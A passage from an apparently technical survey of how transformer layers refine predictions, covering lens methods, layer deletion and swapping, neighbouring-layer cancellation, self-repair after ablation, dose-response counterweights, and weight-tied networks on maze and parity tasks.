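Training a lens to match the network's final output can also hide intermediate steps. Suppose a network is asked for the capital of Mozart's native country, and it first represents Austria and then looks up Vienna. A tuned lens could learn to translate the representation of Austria directly into "Vienna", and would then show the answer before the network had computed it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The newer Jacobian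 lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, translates a state using the average effect of small changes in that state on the final state. Its readings also don't prove that the network uses the information they show, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out.

### How far a state singles out its own end point

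Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, compared states directly instead of decoding them. They ran six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families, on 1,024 web-text passages of 256 tokens each. They compared the state after each layer with the same passage's final state, called its end point, and with the end points of the other 1,023 passages. They counted another passage's end point as a competitor if it was closer to the current state than the passage's own end point was.

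From the first layer on, the hidden state in all six models was closer to its own end point than to the average alternative. By ordinary (Euclidean) distance, however, hundreds of individual alternatives were still closer than that end point through much of the depth of five models. Their number then fell sharply. By cosine distance, which compares only directions, it often fell earlier.

A small, gradual change in direction can eliminate most competitors, so a sharp fall need not mean that the network reached its answer suddenly. If the end points pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a state whose cosine with its own end point was 0.01 would have about 270 competitors out of 1,023, and one whose cosine was 0.05 would have fewer than one on average. Real end points are clustered, so the actual numbers differ, but the effect can still occur.

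Early states' preference for their own end point is also weaker evidence than it seems. Some similarity is expected because the final state is a sum that includes the early states. Mudarisov and colleagues checked how much of the preference came from the current input token by comparing passages that ended in the same token. The preference shrank but remained. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36% of the alternatives with the same last token were competitors by cosine distance, compared with 6% of those with a different last token.

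The most informative result is that, by cosine distance, new competitors appeared even at depths where the total was falling. The network was therefore not simply eliminating candidates from a fixed list, and the state did not follow a straight path to its end point. If x is the state, y its own end point and z another one, then z is a competitor exactly when ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖² is negative. The squared length of x cancels, so this difference changes at a constant rate along a straight line. It cannot be negative at y, so once it has reached zero or more on the way there, it cannot become negative again. A similar argument works for cosine distance. The new competitors don't establish whether the path curved or doubled back, and Mudarisov and colleagues caution that they don't establish an internal search either.

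In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, the state's direction moved closer to that of the end point, but its Euclidean distance from the end point hardly changed. A contraction would have reduced that distance at every step. The lack of change matters less for the prediction than for convergence, because the final normalization removes the state's length before the unembedding.

### Settling or running out of layers

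All of these measures except the loss on the true word use the last layer as their reference. The KL divergence from the final output and the number of competitors are zero at that layer by definition, even if the state is still changing.

In GPT-2 XL, the top token can stay the same for many layers and still change near the end, as it did for two of the idioms on which the model was least certain. For "on the", the top token was "verge" from layer 22 to layer 47, then "nose" at layer 48. For "never", it was "theless" from layer 8 to layer 42, followed by "forget" and a comma, and the correct "mind" appeared only at the last layer. Both final tokens had probabilities of only 2% to 3%, so a small shift among many similarly likely candidates could have changed the order. For "pie in the", "sky" led for the last eleven layers and ended near certainty, which is better evidence that the prediction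 had settled. The model's internal state could still have been changing in ways that did not affect the top token.

Belrose and colleagues define the prediction depth of an example as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing. In Pythia-12B, examples with a greater prediction depth also tended to take longer to learn, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on eleven tasks. This suggests that harder examples use more of the network. But the measure gives a depth to every example, including those whose top token changes at the last layer and might have changed again if the network had more layers.

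The states themselves show little sign of converging, unlike those in the halving system, where the last steps are the smallest. Belrose and colleagues found that the pattern of variation in the state often changes abruptly at the final layer, and Mudarisov and colleagues found that the set of Euclidean competitors changes mainly near the end.

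## What happens when transformer layers are skipped or compared

A lens shows only the part of the state that it can translate into tokens. Researchers can measure a layer's contribution more directly by removing the layer, moving it or scaling its output, and recording how the rest of the network changes. They can also compare the layers' corrections as vectors, without decoding them.

### Deleting and swapping layers

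Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran roughly the same experiments on language models that Veit and colleagues had run on image classifiers. They deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. In every model, however, deleting or moving the first layer left the predictions close to guesswork. In some models, swapping the last two layers was almost as damaging.

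In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some layers commute, meaning that their order hardly matters. This would fit refinement but doesn't establish it, since steps can commute whether or not they move towards the same target. For example, halving the distance to 1 and cutting that distance by a third leaves a third of the original distance in either order. Adding 1 and adding 2 also commute, but the amount each adds doesn't depend on whether the other has been applied. To tell these cases apart, one has to delete a step and see whether the later steps change.

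### Whether later layers respond to a missing one

Csordás, Manning and Potts ran this test in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), mainly on Llama 3.1 70B and ten grade-school maths problems. They skipped a layer by passing its input on unchanged, then measured how much each later layer's correction changed, relative to its normal length. In the halving system, the corrections from 9 are −4, −2, −1 and so on. If we skip the first, the next two become −4 and −2 instead of −2 and −1, so every later correction changes by 100%. In the counter, later corrections do not change.

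Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama strongly changed what later layers did. The effect was much smaller for layers in the second half, although they mattered about as much for the output. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second-half layers do important but mostly independent work. They call this refinement, but by this test the second half behaves more like the counter than the halving system.

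A slow solver would also be hard to detect. If each step covers 5% of the remaining distance, skipping one changes the later corrections by only about 5%. After the 40 layers in the second half of this 80-layer model, such a solver would still have 13% of the distance left. The test therefore rules out fast convergence, but not weak feedback between late layers.

A second version of the experiment skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Layers in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because what a layer writes at one token can reach later tokens only through attention in a higher layer, and the last layer has no layer above it. But that alone would produce a gradual decline, and the measured effect dropped sharply near the middle.

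Several other measurements change at about the same depth:

- The corrections become much smaller relative to the state, especially those from attention, before growing again in the last few layers.
- The cosine between a correction and the state it joins turns from mostly negative to positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a change from erasing features to strengthening them.
- Logit-lens predictions begin to approach the final output.
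- In arithmetic problems, replacing an earlier token's state with an average one stops affecting the answer.

They therefore conclude that the second half of the layers mostly adjusts the current prediction. These layers change the output for the current token, but their results have little effect on later layers or on other tokens.

The smaller relative corrections are weaker evidence for iterative refinement than the interventions are. The state grows as layers add to it, so a correction of constant length becomes smaller relative to the state. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, discourages later layers from compensating with larger corrections. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) also finds that neighbouring states are very similar but that the changes accumulate over depth. If every layer turned the state by 11 degrees in a new random direction, neighbouring states would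 have a cosine of 0.98, but after 30 layers the state would be nearly 60 degrees from where it started.

The size of a correction is also a poor measure of its importance. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated the layers of small models with simple maps that use only a token's own state. These maps reproduced the direction of most corrections almost perfectly. But when Yoo substituted them for the real layers, the output tended to change more where the approximation error was larger. The average rank correlation between the two was 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. This shows that a map can closely match a correction's direction and still leave out something the output depends on. It does not show that the missing part has a special function, because larger errors should do more damage in any network.

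Not all models show the change near mid-depth. Csordás and colleagues found a weaker version in most Qwen 3 models, and Qwen 3 32B used all its layers. In that model, the layers before about layer 40 made little use of earlier layers' results from previous tokens. A single layer near layer 40 then gathered most of that information. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping late layers also has little effect in protein models. In those that do not generate their sequences in order, skipping some early layers had little effect too.

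### Do harder problems use more layers?

Each layer can use only the results of the layers before it, so a model that solves a problem in several dependent steps within one forward pass has to carry out the later steps in later layers. Theory predicts that long enough chains of steps need more depth. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples at each level, they found that the score did not rise with the difficulty of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

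They also trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B model, which has fewer layers. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. This comparison covered only one pair of models, and a linear map can miss new computations that take up little of the state. However, among 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher even after accounting for width.

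Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 64-layer base model, the corrections began to strengthen the state at layer 43 on everyday sentence completions and at layer 46 on both grade-school and competition maths. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their depth either, so they seem to gain from producing more text rather than from doing more in each forward pass. But the measures can disagree badly. For one 1.5B reasoning model on grade-school maths, one criterion based on the logit lens put the transition at layer 1 and another put it at layer 23.

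Averages over long answers may also hide a difference at the one token where the model must combine the facts. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* by using questions about family stories with one-word answers, such as "grandson", and varying the number of relationships from two to ten. In some larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the correct answer became readable several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Small models showed little difference.

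Curth and colleagues then changed one relationship in a story and restored the original state at a single token and layer, to see whether the original answer came back. This let them trace how information moved between tokens, and the models generally used more layers to move it when the chain was longer. The evidence for the pretrained models is limited, but it suggests the earlier null results partly reflect the choice of task and measure.

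Training also affects how models use their layers. Transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps, while fine-tuning a Llama model had only a marginal effect. Curth and colleagues found clearer adaptation after fine-tuning, especially when they did not try to preserve the model's general language ability. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that depth helps only if the information one layer extracts affects what the next one extracts. Transformers trained on tasks that require this dependence learned to work this way, and interventions on their intermediate states changed which information later layers extracted. Ordinary layers can therefore build on each other, even if pretrained models often make little use of this.

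### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the corrections of every pair of layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), corrections from neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2 that reached −0.4 in some pairs. If layers simply accumulated information, their corrections should be roughly at right angles or point in similar directions. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Corrections from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, and GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern.

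If two corrections are equally long and have a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first, measured along the first one's direction, so most of what a layer writes survives the next layer. The cancellation is still larger than chance would explain, because a cosine below −0.1 would be about three standard deviations from the average for independent layers, even after allowing for the directions each layer tends to use.

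In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pretraining, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger and spread to more layers. It is more common at tokens whose meaning depends on context. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 layer pairs with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the token "sustainability".

To test whether one layer responds to the layer before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's correction between zero and twice its normal size. As they increased the correction, the next layer opposed it more, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed it, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network. This resembles the compensation other researchers see after deleting a component.

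They then calculated how small changes to a layer's input affect its output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the main directions of the earlier layer's correction fell into two groups. In one, the response was about −1, so the next layer removed all of any added amount. In the other, it was about +0.5, so the next layer added about half as much again. Most responses were close to zero where the layers did not oppose each other.

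### Refinement, overshoot or temporary storage

The scaling test detects feedback, which a process needs in order to converge. In the halving system, the first two corrections from 9 are −4 and −2. If we double the first to −8, the state lands on 1 and the second correction becomes 0. The change in the second correction offsets half of the extra −4, even though the two original corrections point the same way. Feedback alone therefore doesn't explain why neighbouring corrections in language models oppose each other.

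Overshoot would explain this. If every step covers 1.5 times the remaining distance to 1, the state goes from 9 to −3, 3, 0 and 1.5, and the corrections are −12, 6, −3 and 1.5. The process converges even though each step partly undoes the one before. Transformers could plausibly overshoot because their layers normalize their input, which removes information about the state's length. A layer might write a larger update than needed so that it has enough effect even when the state is long, and the next layer would then trim the excess.

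Patrawala and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. Simple trimming should shrink the earlier correction evenly, but the next layer removes some directions and amplifies others. The pattern also persists in Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which place their normalization differently. The amplified directions also matter for convergence. A response of +0.5 makes a small difference between two states grow by at least half in that direction, so these layers are not contractions in Euclidean distance.

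Patrawala and colleagues propose instead that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones, which they call "propose-and-reject". In the number "1,808,202", for example, a layer processing the last three digits might add features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might keep only the correct one. This would refine a representation, although the candidates need not be guesses about the next token. The hypothesis is consistent with the selective cancellation and its link to context, but they did not test it directly.

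The removed content could also be temporary storage. A two-layer computation may need an intermediate value that is useless afterwards, and deleting it frees space in the state. Patrawala and colleagues object that any later layer could delete the value, which would give more layers time to use it, but this objection is weak if only the next layer needs it. Hiding the removed directions from the next layer would help distinguish the two explanations. If the directions hold an intermediate value, the rest of that layer's output should get worse, but if they hold wrong candidates, hiding them could do little harm. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports selective feedback between neighbouring layers but does not show that the removed content was a mistake.

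This feedback is concentrated in the first two thirds of the network. Csordás and colleagues found that layers depend on one another least in the second half, even though that is where predictions become readable through a lens and processing seems most like refinement.

### Stages with different jobs

Lad and colleagues explained their deletion results by dividing the forward pass into four stages:

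| Stage | Proposed job | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine tokens into words and names | Early attention favours nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | A simple classifier best distinguishes senses of a word such as "bank" in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about mid-depth |
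| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end |

Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate and allow stages to overlap within a layer. Later researchers kept the general idea but drew the boundaries differently. According to Curth and colleagues, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proposed three stages in 2025, for mixing, compression and refinement. Csordás and colleagues questioned part of the evidence for the first stage, because a fall in attention to the last few tokens could mean that later layers attend to tokens further back. They also saw a sharp change near the middle of the network, where Lad and colleagues had described a gradual one.

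The stage view conflicts with refinement only if refinement means that every layer performs the same kind of step on one prediction. The first layer clearly does something no other layer can replace, and so does the layer in Qwen 3 32B that gathers information from earlier tokens. In a weaker version, like the one Greff and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, refinement happens only within each stage.

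The weak alignment between corrections and the loss gradient also lets layers do different jobs, since a layer can mostly combine tokens, build features or clear space and still tend to lower the loss. The last stage comes closest to repeating a single step. When Lad and colleagues ran a group of five layers from the second half twice, predictions became more confident. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. They tried only a few repetitions, so the results don't establish that predictions would converge with more.

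### A check on tables of data

Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran similar tests on six tabular foundation models. These transformers receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. They don't have to assemble words or predict the next token, so testing them helps to separate general properties of deep transformers from those specific to language.

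Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late one did little. Repeating some layers slightly improved two of the models. In tabular models, Rezaei Balef and colleagues found similar stages, which they renamed to suit tables, but the last layer mattered less than it does in language models. Tabular models were also more sensitive to having their layers swapped. Swapping would have no effect if all layers performed the same step, so layers that look redundant when skipped can still differ.

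They also trained a small model that applied one layer up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six different layers, while a model that applied its single layer once did clearly worse. The task evidently doesn't require six different functions, at least at this scale. But similar accuracy doesn't mean that the six-layer model learned to repeat one step, since training can produce different solutions to the same problem.

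## How later layers compensate for damage to earlier ones

An optimizing system in Flint's sense still tends towards its target after something disturbs it. Skipping a layer disturbs a language model, but its prediction often stays the same. Later layers may have corrected the state, or the skipped layer may have mattered little. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing what a component contributes with what the output loses when they remove it.

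### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the output if every later component kept writing what it wrote in the undamaged run. The total effect is the change in the output when later components can respond to the removal.

Three steps of the halving system take 9 to 2, with corrections of −4, −2 and −1. If we drop the −4 and keep the other two corrections fixed, the run ends at 6 instead of 2, so the direct effect is 4. If we let the two remaining steps adjust their corrections, the run ends at 3, so the total effect is only 1. The later steps therefore compensate for three quarters of the loss. In the counter, the direct and total effects are always equal.

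For language models, researchers usually measure a component's direct and total effects on the logit of one token, its score before softmax. The final state is a sum that includes each component's output, so applying the unembedding to one component's output, with the normalization held fixed, gives its direct effect. Removing a component also deprives later layers of information they use, so one would expect the total effect to be at least as large.

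### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn. They used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. They drew replacements from 15 other prompts because the result depended heavily on which prompt they used.

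For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to add more to the predicted token's logit, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some later MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

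The MLP layers accounted for more of the response deeper in the network. At layer 23 they produced almost all of it, and a straight line relating the response to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The line's slope was below one for every layer past the 13th, so compensation was incomplete on average.

Wang and colleagues had earlier seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected the cause was dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would make backups useful. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates for damage and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for a kind of damage that never occurs in use, since it gains nothing by doing so. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components.

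### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same compensation on ordinary text and in smaller components. An attention layer consists of several heads that work separately. They resample-ablated single heads in several model families, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama, on up to a million tokens of pretraining text, and defined

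self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components overcorrected and the model did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects that were not clearly related to how much performance fell when they were removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

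The first is LayerNorm, the normalization before the unembedding, which works even if no later attention or MLP layer responds. Removing a head often shortens the state, because the head's output tends to point the same way as the rest. Dividing by a smaller length then amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

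For example, suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than a third of the loss. Rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap the percentage for each token between 0 and 100.

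The other mechanism is anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron in the last layer offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

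Iterative inference would also predict self-repair. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Normally the earliest of these heads does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal that a name is needed remains in the state, and a later head can act on it.

Some evidence supports this idea. Adding three times the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to the state that head reads reduced its direct effect, as one would expect if its output signals that the job is done. But other heads responded by contributing more, and heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, did not seem to be repaired at all. The amount of self-repair can't settle the matter, because the halving system recovered 75% of its loss and the neuron that subtracts 0.7x recovers a similar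 70%.

### Ablation as a dose

The subtracting neuron offsets the damage without detecting it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair in general works this way, because the components that seem to compensate already oppose the signal in the undamaged model, and ablation removes that signal. A single ablation is not enough to distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so they varied the signal gradually.

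Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the incorrect ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for between 53% and 57% of the margin.

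To see how the dose works, suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The dose λ is +1 at the neuron's normal value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value, so on the true statement the activation is 4 + 2λ. Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, then amounts to a dose of −2, which is stronger than a full swap. On the false statement the activation is 4 − 2λ, so the same zero is a dose of +2 and exaggerates the normal signal. In general, setting the activation to v gives the dose

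λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the replacement. If it comes from a statement of the same kind, the dose is near +1 and little changes, but if it comes from the opposite kind, the dose is near −1. This may explain part of the noise in earlier measurements.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component contributed to the margin. They replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, whose core they had shifted by the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the correct verdict and a negative one opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, the range in which natural activations lie, they describe the contribution by a straight line:

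E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no true-or-false signal, and γ is the component's response to that signal. A component is called a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive. Of the 81 later components tested, mostly single neurons, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. In the undamaged model λ is 1, so the core's signal already reaches the verdict through each counterweight with a negative sign. Some counterweights still support the verdict on balance, because "own" is positive and larger than the opposing part.

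Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of the Mistral model is one of the stronger counterweights. On true statements its fitted line is E(λ) = −0.404 − 0.399λ, which gives these values:

| Dose λ | State of the core | Fitted line | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Normal | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | Full swap to the false partner's value | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | Twice the full swap | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | Three times the full swap | +1.59 | +1.49 |
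| −7 | Four times the full swap | +2.39 | +1.44 |

At a dose of 0, the line gives −0.40. An experimenter who neutralized the core would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude that the neuron was compensating, although its coefficients had not changed. Within the fitted range, the neuron only stops opposing the verdict. The paper also reports a change from −1.5 to +3.2 for this neuron, but that figure adds true and false statements together and compares doses of +1 and −7. The +3.2 comes from activations far outside the natural range, where the line no longer holds.

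The 68 components passed a test of whether γ differs from zero, which doesn't show that the response is linear. To check linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the responses at +½ and −½. The line explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted these points better, so the straight line is an approximation. Their account still requires a gradual response, whereas a backup that switches on at some level of damage should produce a response that stays flat and then rises.

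The size of γ could also be partly predicted from the trained weights. It tended to be larger when the core's output aligned more closely with what a later component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The models responded to the dose in the same way before instruction tuning. If counterweights operate in every ordinary forward pass, training can favour them for reasons unrelated to damage, which would remove the puzzle about Chinchilla.

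### Two estimates of rescaling

Ahmad and colleagues also checked how much of the effect came from renormalization. They examined three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, at a dose of −7, and at most 0.6% at −1. Renormalization also cannot change a contribution from opposing to supporting, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

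The 4.5% is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 30%, because the 4.5% is a share of the change in a later neuron and the 30% is a share of the ablated head's direct effect. The interventions also differ. Removing a head usually shortens the state, but swapping in the opposite signal may not, and a large dose of that signal can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not apply to ablations that delete a component. Self-repair after deletion therefore has at least two sources, even if every compensating neuron is a counterweight.

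### Dormant backups

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) take the rival view that some components are dormant until others fail. They studied GPT-2 small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowered the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensated. When they also froze the most important backups at their undamaged outputs, the margin fell sharply. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

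A counterweight can produce all of these signs even though it never switches on. Suppose an early head contributes 1 to the margin, and a later head contributes 0.4 minus 0.4 times the early head's contribution. In the undamaged model the later head contributes 0, so it looks dormant, and removing it leaves the margin unchanged. Removing the early head lowers the margin by only 0.6, because the later head now contributes 0.4. Removing both lowers it by 1, which is about 1.7 times the sum of the two separate reductions.

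Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of their intervention in the same circuit. Of the ten later heads it could reach, seven responded linearly, and all seven acted to offset the change. Five of these were known backups, which responded weakly, with γ between −0.02 and −0.13. By far the strongest response, −0.89, came from a head already known to suppress whichever token the model is about to predict. These results support the view that the compensating heads in that circuit already oppose earlier ones in the undamaged model, rather than lying dormant until damage occurs. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be wrong if a component had no such coupling in the undamaged model but became active after an ablation, and they have not ruled out finding one elsewhere.

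### Lower sensitivity or a return to the target

A standing response with a negative slope can restore a disturbed state. One step of the halving system adds 0.5 − 0.5x, which has the same form as the dose law, with "own" at 0.5 and γ at −0.5. It restores x because x is the whole state and the step repeats. If the state instead has two numbers, and a later layer cancels 70% of any change in the first and ignores the second, disturbing each by 10 leaves an error of 3 in the first and 10 in the second. This layer makes the output less sensitive to one signal, but an optimizing system has to return to its target after many kinds of disturbance.

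The MLP layers in Chinchilla, the anti-erasure neurons, and the 52 counterweights are good evidence for reduced sensitivity, and the partial cancellation between neighbouring layers in undamaged passes resembles it. The same experiments give little evidence that later layers return the state to a target. After a full swap of the core, with every later component free to respond, the four models lost more than half of their verdict margin. At a dose of −3, all four gave the wrong verdict on average. The Mistral neuron also pushes against the correct verdict when there is no damage, whereas a correction towards a target should vanish once the state reaches it.

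Gong and colleagues tested scope more directly by removing other sets of three heads, chosen to damage the answer about as much as removing the three name-copying heads did. Their method then failed to pick out the backups, with an AUC of about 0.40 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.94 when the name-copying heads were removed. The backups therefore seem to respond to the particular signal that the name-copying heads write, because if they corrected errors in the answer, they should have responded to the other removals too.

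Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) tested a broader disturbance in *Transformer Dynamics*. They replaced the state of Llama 3.1 8B at various layers with points from a two-dimensional plane that captures its main variation, then followed its path through the later layers. They describe the paths as self-correcting, with attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. However, states that they moved near the end of the network, or to certain points on the plane, often finished far from the normal path. The test used only one prompt, and a return within two dimensions is little evidence that the state recovered in the other 4,094. The state also grows with depth, so what later layers add can outweigh an early disturbance without cancelling it.

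In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) instead damaged the input by deleting, replacing or misspelling parts of it. Small transformers trained only on intact number sequences could still continue damaged ones correctly, but accuracy fell steadily as the damage increased. In successful runs, the state at the final token pointed in nearly the same direction as in an undamaged run. A network can do this by inferring the pattern from the remaining numbers, in which case its state may never have moved far enough to need restoring.

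The dose experiments do not rule out restoration in other settings. They tested only true-or-false verdicts at a single token and one name-copying circuit, not how a model responds to damage while it writes a long answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the verdict task because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other components. Any restoring process in a fixed stack also has only as many steps as there are layers after the damage, a limit that weight-tied networks do not have.

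## Maze and parity networks that keep improving with more steps

Weight-tied networks can run for any number of steps, so they allow a better test of whether extra steps help and whether the state returns after a disturbance. Researchers have studied both questions in small networks trained on easy puzzles and then run for longer on harder ones.

### Easy puzzles in training, harder ones in testing

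In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) introduced three such tasks. In the parity task, which they call prefix sums, the input is a string of zeros and ones. Each output bit is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. In the maze task, the network receives a picture of a maze and marks the path from start to finish. In the chess task, it marks the best move. An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right.

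The networks repeated one residual block of four layers. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with 20 repetitions solved about half of 13 × 13 mazes, and five extra repetitions raised this to more than 70%. Parity networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90% of somewhat longer strings when given extra steps. In a typical run, the early bits became correct before the later ones, much as in a simple program that works from left to right.

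### Overthinking and two remedies

Running these networks for much longer made them worse. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022), accuracy on 13 × 13 mazes peaked at 86% around step 40 and then declined. Bansal and colleagues called this overthinking and proposed two remedies.

The first is input injection, which the paper calls recall. The second is progressive training, which runs the network for a random number of steps, treats the resulting state as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the answer after another random number of steps. Only the second group of steps affects the weight update. A network that behaved differently on its fifth step would do badly under this training, because the count can restart anywhere in the run.

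The networks trained on 32-bit strings and 9 × 9 mazes, using at most 30 steps, and were then tested on much larger puzzles. The table gives the peak average accuracy.

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59 × 59 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate weights in every block | 0% | 0% |
| Tied weights | 0% | 0% |
| Tied weights, progressive training | 11% | 0% |
| Tied weights, input injection | 96% | 83% |
| Tied weights, both remedies | 97% | 97% |

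Input injection made the largest difference. Progressive training helped on mazes and roughly halved the number of steps needed on strings. Networks with both solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201 × 201 and got a single pixel wrong in another 20. On chess puzzles the gain was small, from 79% to 83%, but accuracy no longer fell after about 70 steps.

The zeros for networks with separate weights are weak evidence about what those networks learned, because a network of about 120 layers is too shallow for 512-bit strings. The last bit of the answer depends on the first bit of the input, 511 places away, and each layer combines only neighbouring positions. The 48-bit strings make a fairer comparison, because the same network is deep enough for them. It solved 27%, while the tied networks with input injection solved more than 99.9%.

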